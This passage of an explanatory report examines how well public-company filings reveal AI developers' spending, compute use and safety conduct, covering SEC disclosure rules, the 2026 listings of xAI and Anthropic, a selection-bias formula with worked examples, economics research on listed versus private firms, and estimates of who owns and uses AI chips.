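# Inferring private frontier AI developers' conduct from public-company disclosures: selection bias and its corrections

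## Which AI developers are listed, and what listing makes them disclose

A company whose shares trade on a stock exchange must publish its accounts, the main risks to its business and much about the people who run it. A private company in the United States can withhold nearly all of this. People who study the artificial intelligence (AI) industry from outside, such as investors, economists and safety researchers, therefore know its listed companies much better than its private ones, and often judge the private ones by what the listed ones publish.

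An outsider who wants to know how much OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent on computing last year, or what its managers do when a new model fails a safety test, has no annual report to consult. OpenAI is private, so it doesn't publish the report that listed companies must file. This has little to do with size. *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) put the company's valuation at about $852 billion in June 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported its finance chief's remark that OpenAI would rank among the 15 biggest companies in the S&P 500 index.

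Outsiders can read the filings of listed companies such as Meta and Alphabet, the owner of Google. Private developers in the same business may spend and behave in much the same way, but their funding can differ. Alphabet can pay for its models out of advertising revenue, whereas OpenAI has relied on investors, who had put more than $180 billion into it by September 2026, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). This difference could well affect how much a developer spends and how soon it releases a model.

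Outsiders risk selection bias here because the firms they can observe may differ systematically from those they can't. Estimating a town's fitness by testing people at its gym has the same problem. Gym members are fitter than their neighbours, and testing more members does not remove the bias. The size of the bias can also change. If the gym halves its fee and less athletic people join, average fitness at the gym falls even though nobody in the town has become less fit.

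How much the bias matters depends on whether an outsider wants to learn about a developer's financial and compute conduct (how much it spends and how much computing it uses) or its safety conduct (how it tests, secures and releases its models). Securities law covers the two very unevenly, even for publicly traded frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the time.

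### What a US listed company must file

Companies listed in the United States file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, and anyone can read them on its EDGAR website. The fullest regular filing is the annual report, Form 10-K. The SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* lists its contents item by item. An outsider interested in spending will want the audited financial statements and management's discussion of the results, which must cover known trends that could materially affect the company. The description of significant physical properties and the material contracts, which companies must attach as exhibits, may also help.

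Companies describe the most significant risks to their business or securities in Item 1A, "Risk Factors". The SEC says they generally describe the risks themselves and not how they address them, though some say more in management's discussion. No item of the form deals with how a developer tests a model before release. The closest is a cybersecurity item, which the SEC added in 2023 and which covers how a company manages the risk of attacks on its systems.

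A company also files a shorter report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of its financial year. It contains interim accounts and any updates on risks and lawsuits.

Outsiders can trust some parts of these documents more than others. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements anywhere in them, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify their accuracy. However, an independent accountant audits only the annual financial statements, not a paragraph about responsible development. The SEC does not vouch for any of it, but its staff review filings and send comments, and must look at every listed company's financial statements at least once every three years.

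The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* describes the current report that companies must file, usually within four business days, after certain events that cannot wait for the next periodic report. These include acquisitions, material new debts and leases, and the early termination of a material contract, all of which bear on a developer's access to computing. Agreements made in the ordinary course of business are exempt, and the guide gives the example of a retail chain leasing one more store. A developer that regularly rents data centers might treat its leases the same way. However, a separate item still requires it to report the basic terms of any lease that amounts to a material financial obligation.

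Few of the events that require an 8-K relate to safety. In 2023 the SEC added material cybersecurity incidents, which could cover the theft of a model. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement. That duty does not extend to most employees. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, which was still private, with a public warning that AI companies were moving quickly and irresponsibly, as Garfinkle recounted. Had Anthropic been listed, the resignation would not by itself have required an 8-K, because Coxon was neither a director nor a senior executive.

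### The prospectus, and what a private company can hold back

A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), must register them, normally on Form S-1. The form includes a prospectus for investors and, according to the broker Fidelity, covers the business model, the competition, the planned use of the money and any material dealings between the company and its directors, among other things. For outsiders, this is often the first systematic account of the company. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on May 20, 2026, has 38 pages of risk factors. On the cover, SpaceX also warns that Elon Musk will control the outcome of shareholder votes and that it will use the exemptions from some governance rules that Nasdaq allows a "controlled company".

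A company can submit a draft S-1 confidentially, answer the SEC staff's comments, and wait to publish until 15 days before it begins marketing the shares to investors. OpenAI announced that it had done so in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), dated June 8, writing, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." The announcement is a few sentences long and contains no figures. Wheatley noted that the number of shares and the target price remained unknown. The SEC's staff therefore have a detailed description of OpenAI's finances that the public has not seen. OpenAI will have to publish the filing if it lists, but the draft may never become public if it doesn't.

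While it remains private, OpenAI can choose who sees its information. Regulation FD generally requires a listed company that gives material information to securities professionals to give it to the public at the same time. A private company can show its accounts only to the investors in a funding round, and newspapers then learn only what the company or its investors choose to pass on. Private companies do publish some things, including safety reports on their models, but they mostly choose what to publish, so their silence is hard to interpret.

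### What "material" means

Much of what appears in a filing depends on whether it is "material". Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to think that it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) quotes this test and applies it to errors in financial statements. In its example, a company has overstated its net income by 4%, and the staff conclude that the managers and the auditor may not ignore the error just because it falls below a customary threshold of 5%. A percentage can serve as a first step, but a small error may still be material if, for instance, it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, affects compliance with regulations or conceals an unlawful transaction.

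The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and is not a rule, but the test it quotes applies throughout the disclosure system and creates two problems for anyone who studies AI developers.

Materiality is relative to a company's size, so a training run that would dominate a small developer's accounts may be too minor for a separate mention in Alphabet's. Two developers could therefore behave identically and disclose different amounts. Qualitative factors partly offset this difference, because SEC staff treat an error in a small segment as more serious if management has presented that segment as important to future profits.

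The other is that, under the test, harm counts only if it would matter to an investor. Suppose a developer finds before release that its model gives useful help to people planning a cyberattack, and fixes the problem at modest cost. A safety researcher would very much like to know, but a reasonable investor might not care unless the finding pointed to lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. If a company's whole business is frontier AI, it seems right that a disaster would nearly always threaten its revenue and so be material. This seems much less true of the near misses and routine test results from which outsiders would judge safety conduct day to day.

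The SEC's present leadership does not want to widen the test. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, called for a "minimum effective dose of regulation" and for disclosure rules rooted in financial materiality. Filings may also become less frequent. On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three 10-Qs a year with one half-year report on a new Form 10-S, which would contain the same types of disclosure (Cohen, Downes and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). It was still a proposal in late November, when four accounting scholars argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. Because each company would choose its own schedule, outsiders would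 have quarterly figures only for the companies that preferred to give them, which would add a small selection problem within the listed group.

### Who is listed in December 2026

Four of the large American developers have been listed for years, including Microsoft and Amazon, which build their own models as well as selling computing to others. In February 2026, the rocket and satellite company SpaceX absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models. SpaceX went public in June, which made xAI part of a listed company.

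Anthropic, the developer of Claude, followed on November 19, when its shares began trading. Its offering raised $81.3 billion, passing SpaceX's $75 billion as the largest in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Anthropic had announced its confidential draft S-1 a week before OpenAI announced its own, according to the University of Georgia's *OpenAI makes move to go public one week after rival Anthropic*, which puts Anthropic's announcement at June 1.

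OpenAI submitted its draft at almost the same time and is still private. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety among other reasons. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The latest report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), puts the listing in the first half of 2027.

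| Developer | Status | Listed since | Main regular filings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Listed, Nasdaq | 1986 | 10-K, 10-Q, 8-K |
| Amazon | Listed, Nasdaq | 1997 | 10-K, 10-Q, 8-K |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Listed, Nasdaq | 2004 | 10-K, 10-Q, 8-K |
| Meta | Listed, Nasdaq | 2012 | 10-K, 10-Q, 8-K |
| Alibaba | Listed, New York and Hong Kong | 2014 | 20-F, 6-K |
| Zhipu | Listed, Hong Kong | January 2026 | Annual and half-year reports |
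| MiniMax | Listed, Hong Kong | January 2026 | Annual and half-year reports |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Listed, Nasdaq | June 2026 | 10-K, 10-Q, 8-K |
| Anthropic | Listed, Nasdaq | November 19, 2026 | 10-K, 10-Q, 8-K |
| OpenAI | Private; confidential draft S-1 | Expects to list in 2027 | None public |
| Mistral, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines | Private at the start of 2026 | – | None |

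The last row is dated earlier than the others and is more likely to be out of date, since a developer can go from private to listed within months. It covers Mistral in France, Moonshot and DeepSeek in China, and two American start-ups founded by former OpenAI executives: Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines.

Disclosure rules differ outside the United States. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, come under Hong Kong's rules, which require annual and half-year reports and prompt disclosure of price-sensitive information, but no quarterly accounts. Mistral would have broadly similar duties if it listed in Europe. Foreign companies listed in New York usually file different forms from American ones. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, files its annual report on Form 20-F, and Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*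 confirms that "foreign private issuers", the SEC's category for most such companies, do not file 10-Qs. An outsider comparing Chinese and American developers quarter by quarter will therefore find gaps on the Chinese side even where the companies are listed.

Until mid-2026, the most capable AI developers were mostly private, with Google as the main exception. Anthropic and the owner of xAI have since gone public, but OpenAI has not. Even Anthropic's public record is still limited, since its prospectus is available but its first 10-K will not appear until 2027.

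## How a listed sample misstates an industry as its coverage changes

Now that xAI and Anthropic are listed, an average over listed AI developers covers a different group of firms than it did a year ago, so it can change even if no developer's conduct does. Simple algebra is enough to calculate the size of that change. Economists have also measured the error across the whole US economy, where government statistics cover both private and listed firms.

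### The size of the bias

Suppose an outsider wants to know the average of something across an industry, such as the share of computing that developers devote to safety tests, but can observe it only at listed companies. Write p for the average among listed firms, q for the average among private firms, and w for the coverage share, which is the fraction of the industry that belongs to listed companies. The average for the whole industry, a, is

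a = wp + (1 − w)q

The selection bias is the difference between what the outsider sees and the truth, p − a. Substituting for a gives p − wp − (1 − w)q, which simplifies to

p − a = (1 − w)(p − q)

The bias is therefore the private share of the industry times the gap between the listed and private averages. It is zero if every firm is listed or if the two averages are equal. With a gap of 40 points, the bias is 2 points when listed firms make up 95% of the industry and 32 points when they make up 20%.

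The right measure of w depends on how the average weights firms. Average profit per dollar of capital weights each firm by its capital, so w must be the listed firms' share of capital. For an average across workers, w must be their share of employment.

A constant bias does little harm to someone who cares about trends. If listed developers always score 20 points below the industry, the outsider gets the level wrong but can still tell whether the industry is improving. The trouble starts when the bias changes, because

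change in p = change in a + change in bias

The bias can change because the gap changes or because coverage does. Writing g for the gap, p − q, and taking averages of the values before and after, the split is exact:

change in bias = (1 − average w) × (change in g) − (average g) × (change in w)

An outside group has scored four hypothetical developers of equal size out of 100 for how thoroughly they test their models. The two listed developers score 40 each and the two private ones score 80 each. One private developer then lists its shares, and no developer's score changes.

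| | Before the listing | After the listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores of listed developers | 40, 40 | 40, 40, 80 |
| Scores of private developers | 80, 80 | 80 |
| Coverage share, w | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Listed mean, p | 40 | 53.3 |
| Private mean, q | 80 | 80 |
| Industry mean, a | 60 | 60 |
| Gap, p − q | −40 | −26.7 |
| Bias, p − a | −20 | −6.7 |

An outsider who followed only the listed mean would report that testing had improved by a third, when it had not improved. The whole apparent trend comes from the bias shrinking by 13.3 points. By the formula above, 8.3 of those points come from higher coverage and 5 from a narrower gap. The gap narrowed only because the newcomer pulled up the listed mean, so a narrowing gap is not in itself evidence that listed developers are catching up. The newcomer's arrival made the listed mean a more accurate estimate of the industry's level, even as it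 created the false trend.

The apparent trend can even have the wrong sign. If all four developers' scores had each fallen by 5 points in the same year, the industry mean would have fallen from 60 to 55, but the listed mean would still have risen from 40 to 48.3.

One defence is to follow only the firms that were listed throughout. In the original example their mean stays at 40, so the false improvement disappears. But this gives the outsider the trend for only two firms, which may differ from the industry's.

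Higher coverage doesn't always bring the listed mean closer to the industry mean, because the effect depends on which firm lists. Suppose the private developers score 20 and 100 instead, so the industry mean is 50 and the bias is −10. If the weaker one lists, coverage rises from a half to three quarters, but the listed mean drops to 33.3 and the bias grows to −16.7.

### Working back to the private firms

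If someone has measured the industry average independently, an outsider can turn the identity round and solve it for the private firms:

q = (a − wp)/(1 − w)

This residual method needs no information from private firms, which makes it attractive for studying companies that publish little, but it does need a reliable figure for the whole industry. National accounts supply one for profits and capital, and chip sales might supply one for AI computing. There is no obvious equivalent for how carefully developers test their models.

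The residual method also multiplies any error in the estimate of a by 1/(1 − w) when it estimates q. Suppose a survey of the four developers puts the industry mean at 63 when it is 60. Before the listing, the method gives the private developers a mean of 86, which is 6 points too high. After the listing, the same survey error gives the remaining private developer a score of 92, which is 12 points too high. At 90% coverage, the 3-point error would become a 30-point error.

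If an industry spent $100 billion, give or take $5 billion, and its listed firms spent $90 billion, then its private firms spent $10 billion, give or take $5 billion. The same $5 billion uncertainty is 5% of the industry's total but 50% of the private firms'.

A wave of listings therefore improves what outsiders know about the industry as a whole but can worsen what they know about the last private firm. This is partly offset because the residual then describes one firm instead of an average of several. The problem also eases if statisticians build the industry total from company filings plus an estimate for everyone else. Only the private part of the total is then uncertain, so the error in the total shrinks as coverage rises, and the multiplier only cancels that reduction.

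Errors in the listed average are also multiplied, by w/(1 − w), which is 1 at 50% coverage and 3 at 75%. Even when the accounts are accurate, these errors arise whenever companies and the compilers of the industry total define the same thing differently. Such differences were important in the most relevant study of US firms.

### Profit rates since 1980

Interest rates have fallen a long way since 1980, but the overall profit rate of US corporations has not. The San Francisco Fed's *Why Are Overall Profits Outpacing Financing Costs?* (2024) puts the divergence at more than 10 percentage points. This is odd, because firms that can borrow cheaply and invest at high returns should keep doing so until the returns fall. One popular explanation is that firms have gained market power. However, the profit figures come from national accounts, which cover all corporations, while the usual figures for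 financing costs come from the bonds and shares of listed ones. If listed and private firms differ, selection bias may explain some of the divergence.

*Profit Puzzles* (Davis, Sollaci and Traina, 2022) compares the profit rates of listed and private firms, measured as profits divided by capital. Its data on listed firms come from Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts, and exclude financial firms, utilities and foreign companies. Its figures for the whole economy come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts. The paper derives the private rate from these two sources using the residual method.

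The listed profit rate reached 20% in the 1970s and averaged about 12% in the 2010s. The aggregate rate was roughly flat over the same decades, so the private rate must have risen. The researchers also found that the listed share of US capital had doubled, from about 30% to about 60%. If that is right, both parts of the bias changed. They concluded that time-varying selection biases "can be severe" for anyone extrapolating from listed firms.

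They labelled this draft preliminary and warned that the measurement error could be large because company accounts and national accounts treat capital differently. The aggregate profit rate was also based on the profits of nonfinancial corporations but on all private nonresidential capital, including that of other kinds of business. This mismatch would make the aggregate rate too low and the residual private rate lower still. As a check, they fixed the coverage share at 30% and then at 50%. Listed rates still fell and private rates still rose, so at least that part of the result didn't depend on rising coverage.

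A year later the same economists redid the accounting. Davis, Sollaci and Traina (2023), in *Profit Puzzles and the Fall of Public-Firm Profit Rates*, switched to the Integrated Macroeconomic Accounts, which the BEA and the Federal Reserve produce jointly, and adjusted the listed firms' accounts to match. The main adjustments were these:

- Companies write off their capital in equal yearly amounts, while the national accounts use a declining rate that leaves a larger stock. They multiplied listed firms' capital by 1.224 to allow for this.
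- Companies treat research and development as a running expense. The national accounts treat it as investment, so they added it to capital and let it lose 29.5% of its value a year.
- Companies count goodwill, the premium they pay when they acquire other businesses, as an asset. They removed it, assuming that it made up 63% of reported intangible assets.

They also now used book value, which is what firms originally paid for their capital less depreciation, in both the numerator and the denominator of the coverage share.

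The doubling of coverage disappeared in the new figures. The listed share of capital climbed from about 20% in the 1950s to about 60% in the 1970s, while Compustat was still adding many of its companies. Since 1980 it has stayed between 50% and 60%, which the economists summarise as a stable 56%. The accounting probably produced much of the rise from 30% in the earlier figures.

The divergence in profit rates remained after corrections. Listed and aggregate returns on book capital were both about 21% until 1980. The aggregate return then stayed there, while the listed return fell to 11% in the late 2010s (the paper's conclusion gives 12% for 2019). Valuing capital at replacement cost reduces the fall to about a third. Correcting for depreciation, research and goodwill barely changed the downward trend.

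Because coverage has been stable, the change in the bias since 1980 must come almost entirely from the gap. In the book figures, the bias went from roughly zero to about −10 percentage points without any large movement of capital between listed and private firms. An outsider therefore can't assume that the bias is stable just because coverage is stable.

The two drafts also give different histories of the gap. In the 2022 draft, private profit rates started well below listed ones and the two converged during the 1980s. In the 2023 draft, they were similar until the late 1970s and then diverged. Listed rates fall and private rates rise in both drafts, but because the starting points differ, the bias shrinks in the first and grows in the second. This seems a more serious revision than the one to coverage, because an outsider who had trusted the first draft would have been right about the direction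 of each group's profit rates but wrong about how far listed firms misrepresent the economy today.

The residual estimate for private firms is also rather imprecise. With the rounded book figures of a 21% aggregate return, an 11% listed return and 56% coverage, the formula gives a private return of about 34%. Coverage of 50% would give 31%, and 60% would give 36%. Each percentage point of error in the aggregate return changes the estimate by 2.3 points. In the introduction to the 2023 draft, the private rate has "almost doubled since 1980", but in the body it has increased by over 50%. The draft's firmest claim is that private firms' returns were over 10 percentage points higher than listed firms' after 2000.

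It is still unclear why the groups diverged. Listed firms are more likely than private ones to make goods, and they are much larger. In 2019, firms with over 10,000 employees had 85% of listed employment but only 30% of employment in the economy as a whole. Carter Davis and colleagues tested whether size or sector could explain the divergence by reweighting the listed firms to match the economy, first by size and then by sector. The profit rate still fell in much the same way. The test is imperfect because they had to use employment shares, as capital shares by type of firm weren't available. But it suggests that an outsider can't recover private firms' behaviour just by picking listed firms of the right size in the right industry.

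They think intangible capital, such as research and software, might explain some of the difference, but they could not test this directly. Private firms may also pay more for their capital because they are riskier or have less access to financial markets. The economists find some support for this in the stable coverage share. If private firms were earning large profits beyond their cost of capital, more firms would presumably stay private, and the listed share of capital would fall.

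Davis and Sollaci, with Anton Bobrov, gave a later, shorter account of this work in a 2024 San Francisco Fed article. The article still reports a private advantage of more than 10 points after 2000 but does not repeat the claim that coverage doubled. It also states that the method cannot show whether private firms operate in more profitable sectors or earn more within the same ones.

### Volatility, where the trends ran in opposite directions

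Researchers who can observe private firms directly don't need the residual method. *Volatility and Dispersion in Business Growth Rates* (2007), by Steven Davis (not Carter Davis), Haltiwanger and colleagues, uses the Census Bureau's Longitudinal Business Database. The database covers all US businesses with paid employees from 1976 to 2001, almost five million firms a year by the end. The paper identifies the listed firms by matching names, addresses and taxpayer numbers to Compustat. For 1990, this matched 92% of the Compustat firms with employees.

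Earlier researchers using only Compustat found that the year-to-year variation in firms' growth had roughly doubled since the early 1960s. This was hard to reconcile with other evidence that jobs were moving between employers less than before.

Steven Davis and colleagues resolved the conflict with census data. They measured how much each firm's employment growth varied over a window of up to ten years and averaged the results, giving larger firms more weight. Between 1982 and 2001, volatility rose from 0.21 to 0.26 among listed firms and fell from 0.60 to 0.42 among private ones. Private firms employed more than two thirds of workers, so volatility fell in the economy as a whole, contrary to what researchers had concluded from listed firms. The same pattern appeared in every major industry group.

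The bias identity fits these numbers. Listed firms had 32.7% of employment in 1980 and 28.6% in 2000. These are the nearest available coverage shares, and they give a bias of about −0.26 in 1982 and −0.11 in 2001. Its size more than halved because the narrowing of the gap outweighed the slight fall in coverage. As in the four-developer example, listed firms became a better guide to the level of volatility while giving the wrong trend.

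Much of the increase in volatility among listed firms came from new listings. Citing work by Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, the study reports that new listings on the main US exchanges rose from 156 a year in 1973–79 to 549 a year in 1980–2001. The newcomers were more volatile than established listed firms, and those that listed in the 1980s and 1990s were more volatile than earlier newcomers. The NBER's *Changing Business Volatility* (2007), a summary of the study, attributes this partly to venture capital, which helped internet and biotech firms go public at an earlier stage.

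Steven Davis and his co-authors measured this effect by estimating the average volatility of listed firms in each year, then adding a separate term for each year of first listing, so that the remaining trend was measured among firms first listed in the same year. Changes in the mix of these cohorts accounted for 67% of the rise in volatility between 1978 and 2001. They accounted for 123% of the rise between 1978 and 2004, so volatility would have fallen if the mix had stayed the same. Size, age and industry together explained little of the rise.

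This is probably the closest historical parallel to AI in 2026. Listing became attractive to a different kind of firm, which changed the average for listed firms. With a few thousand firms, a researcher can separate the newcomers' effect from changes in the behaviour of existing firms. xAI and Anthropic are each more or less a cohort of one, so the same regression would have almost no data, although an outsider can still calculate the listed average with and without them.

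### Concentration, where one missing firm can spoil the answer

A missing firm distorts an industry average only in proportion to its share of the industry and its difference from the other firms. Its effect on other statistics can be harder to predict. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of how far a few firms dominate an industry, is the sum of all firms' squared market shares. Four equal firms with 25% each give an index of 2,500. If one of them is private and drops out of the data, the other three appear to have a third each and the index rises to 3,333. But if the missing firm had 70% of the market and the others 10% each, the true index is 5,200, and the data still give 3,333. The listed data alone therefore cannot show whether the index is too high or too low.

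The agricultural company Cargill was the 14th largest company in the United States but does not appear in Compustat because it is private, according to ITIF's *Compustat Data* (2024), a critical briefing by a technology policy think tank. Compustat-based estimates of concentration in Cargill's industries, such as chocolate manufacturing, could therefore be too high or too low.

In *The Limitations of Industry Concentration Measures Constructed with Compustat Data*, Ali, Klasa and Yeung (2009) compared concentration indices calculated from Compustat with indices from the Census of Manufactures, which includes private firms. The correlation was only 13%. A researcher can subtract a constant error, but a correlation this low means that the Compustat indices barely indicate which industries are more concentrated. When Ali, Klasa and Yeung repeated several published finance studies with the census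 measure, the results changed substantially.

*A note on industry concentration measurement* (Decker and Williams, 2023) extended the comparison to 2017 and beyond manufacturing. Looking mainly at the share of sales going to the largest four or eight firms, it found correlations between the two sources that were generally below 0.2 and typically nearer 0.1. Listed firms were also a poor guide to the trend in concentration. From 2002 to 2017, the correlation between changes in the two sources was never above 0.2, and for some measures it was negative.

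This is partly because most industries contain few listed firms. Compustat has four or fewer firms in about 70% of the most detailed industry categories, so the four largest firms automatically have 100% of listed sales. Concentration this extreme almost never occurs in the census data.

Decker and Williams also tried a partial correction, dividing the sales of the largest listed firms by the BEA's figure for the whole industry's sales, private firms included. The correlation for the four-firm share rose to between 0.25 and 0.37, depending on the year. A good industry total therefore helps, but leading private firms are still missing from the list of top firms, and Compustat still assigns all of a company's sales to a single industry. Both problems would affect an attempt to measure concentration in AI from filings, because OpenAI would be missing from the list and Amazon's total would include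 its retail sales.

### Coverage depends on what one counts

The studies so far put the listed share of the US economy at from under 1% to about 60%, mostly because they count different things. Listed companies make up less than 1% of US firms, a bit under a third of employment and, on the 2023 estimate, 56% of corporate capital.

The trends differ as well. Schlingemann and Stulz (2020), in *Have Exchange-Listed Firms Become Less Important for the Economy?*, divided the number of employees at US listed firms by total non-farm payrolls, excluding government, for each year from 1973 to 2019. The listed share fell from 41.4% to 29.0%, with most of the decline in the 1980s. The listed contribution to GDP also fell, though it reached its low earlier, in 1993 for industrial firms, and then levelled off. That estimate is rougher because it requires each firm's labour costs, which fewer than 15%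 of firms disclose.

Listed firms' share of employment thus fell while their share of capital, at least from 1980, held steady. Carter Davis and colleagues infer that listed firms have become more capital-intensive relative to private ones. A researcher who applied the employment share to capital, or the reverse, would misestimate the bias and, if coverage was changing, the trend.

Schlingemann and Stulz also split the fall in employment coverage into two parts. If each sector had kept its 1973 weight in the economy, coverage would have risen by 3.7 percentage points. But the sectors where listing is common shrank, which lowered coverage by 16.5 points. Manufacturing accounts for nearly all of that drop. In 2019, listed firms had 79.6% of manufacturing employment but 3.6% of employment in education and health services, which had grown very quickly. Coverage can therefore change a great deal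 without any firm listing or delisting, if private and listed firms grow at different rates.

The choice of starting date matters too. Roe and Wang (2025), in *Half the Firms, Double the Profits*, found that the investment, revenue and employment of listed firms have grown in line with the economy since 1996, although there are far fewer of them. This is broadly compatible with Schlingemann and Stulz, who found a decline that came mostly before then. The number of listed companies can also be a misleading measure of coverage, since mergers can halve it while listed companies still own the same businesses.

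Company accounts cover operations worldwide, while most official totals are national. Schlingemann and Stulz could not separate foreign employees from domestic ones, so they describe their figures as upper limits. For the firms that Steven Davis and colleagues matched to census records, the census counted only 72.5% as many employees in 2000 as the firms had reported to shareholders. Workers abroad account for a large part of the difference.

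In narrower industries this can make the residual method fail outright. Decker and Williams found many industries in which the sales of listed companies exceeded the BEA's total for all companies, which puts the coverage share above 100%. Subtracting listed sales from the total then gives private firms negative sales. A negative figure alerts the researcher to the error, but a coverage share of 80% that should be 65% produces a plausible figure for private firms that nobody has an obvious reason to question.

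Market value is the easiest weight to obtain for a listed company, but it is a poor substitute for the others. Schlingemann and Stulz report that differences in employment explained more than half of the variation in market value among listed firms in most years of the 1970s and early 1980s, but less than a fifth by the late 2010s. Market value reflects the profits investors expect, and for AI developers those expectations are very large relative to present activity. A coverage share based on valuations would therefore be an unreliable measure of how much of the industry's computing or spending appears in anyone's filings.

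## How much AI compute and capital listed companies' filings cover

Listed companies owned at least 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. On the same date, however, the two of the five best-equipped frontier developers that belonged to listed companies used only about 42% of the computing used by all five. The ownership share is the better measure of coverage for studying how much money goes into AI hardware, while the share of use is better for studying what developers do with it.

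The 2026 listings of SpaceX and Anthropic widened coverage by use to about 72% and barely affected coverage by ownership.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, measures computing capacity (compute) in "H100-equivalents". It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, so a chip rated twice as fast counts as two. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. All five were listed throughout, so the 8-point rise came from their compute growing faster than other owners', not from new listings.

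The listed share is higher than 71%, but by an uncertain amount. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. xAI, then private, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents in its two Memphis data centers, or nearly 3% of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide. Various other owners held the remaining fifth, including listed companies such as Tesla and the cloud company CoreWeave. If every owner except xAI had been listed, coverage would have been 97%.

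Epoch AI estimates these ownership figures, which appear in no filing, by starting from the revenue that chipmakers report and working out who the buyers were. Nvidia disclosed that its five largest cloud and "hyperscaler" customers (the companies with the biggest data centers) made up slightly over half of its data-center revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. Epoch divides that revenue among the five using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Epoch also counts all the chips that Google and Amazon design as belonging to those two companies, which is why the five's share of the world's compute is much larger than their share of Nvidia's sales.

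The analysts' estimates mostly stop in early 2025, so the split among companies after that is partly extrapolated. This has little effect on w, because attributing chips to Meta instead of Microsoft doesn't change the total for listed companies.

### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. When Microsoft buys chips and rents them to OpenAI, Microsoft includes the purchase in the capital expenditure it reports to the SEC. It doesn't have to report how many of its chips OpenAI uses, or whether OpenAI trains new models on them or runs existing ones for customers.

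Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tries to fill this gap for five developers. The estimates below are for December 2025 and come from its accompanying methodology, *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). They cover research, training and running models for customers.

| Developer | Status in December 2025 | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Top of range divided by bottom |
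| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Private | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, listed | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | Private | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Part of Meta, listed | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 |
| xAI | Private | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 1.3 |

The two laboratories inside listed companies have the widest ranges in their compute estimates. OpenAI files nothing, but its range is narrower because it chose to publish the electrical capacity of the data centers it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates the number of chips from that capacity, using the wattage of Nvidia's servers and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, and gets 1.74 million H100-equivalents. As a check, it also calculates the number from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 and typical rental prices, and gets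 1.64 million.

Epoch's estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch widened the range because a competitor's estimate may be biased.

Google's filings and public remarks help much less than one might expect in estimating DeepMind's compute. Epoch estimates that Alphabet owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which 3.4 million were running. Alphabet's finance chief has said that around half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud. Epoch assumes that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total. Both percentages involve a lot of guesswork, and DeepMind's overall share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Epoch similarly assumes that Meta's AI laboratory gets about half of the company's compute and that the systems that choose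 posts and advertisements get the rest, an assumption it calls "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

xAI has the narrowest range, largely because SpaceX made specific statements about its data centers, including in its prospectus. Going public did help outsiders in that case, but probably because xAI runs a few enormous sites and used nearly all of them itself at the time. Alphabet has been listed for far longer, and its laboratory's compute is still uncertain by a factor of 2.5.

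### What the 2026 listings changed

The five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory used 2.6 million of these, which gives w = 42%. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the 90% range is roughly 33% to 52%.

Counting xAI as listed adds 10 points to w and counting Anthropic adds 19, which raises w to 72%, with a range of roughly 64% to 78%. The whole 30-point increase comes from reclassifying the two developers, because the calculation holds the location and use of every chip fixed. The private share falls by about half, from 58% to 28%, and the selection bias would have fallen by the same proportion if the gap between listed and private developers had stayed the same.

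The developers did grow during 2026, of course. Epoch has not published a full set of estimates for the end of the year, but its growth figures are enough for a rough scenario:

- OpenAI and Anthropic each quadruple their compute, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggested they would.
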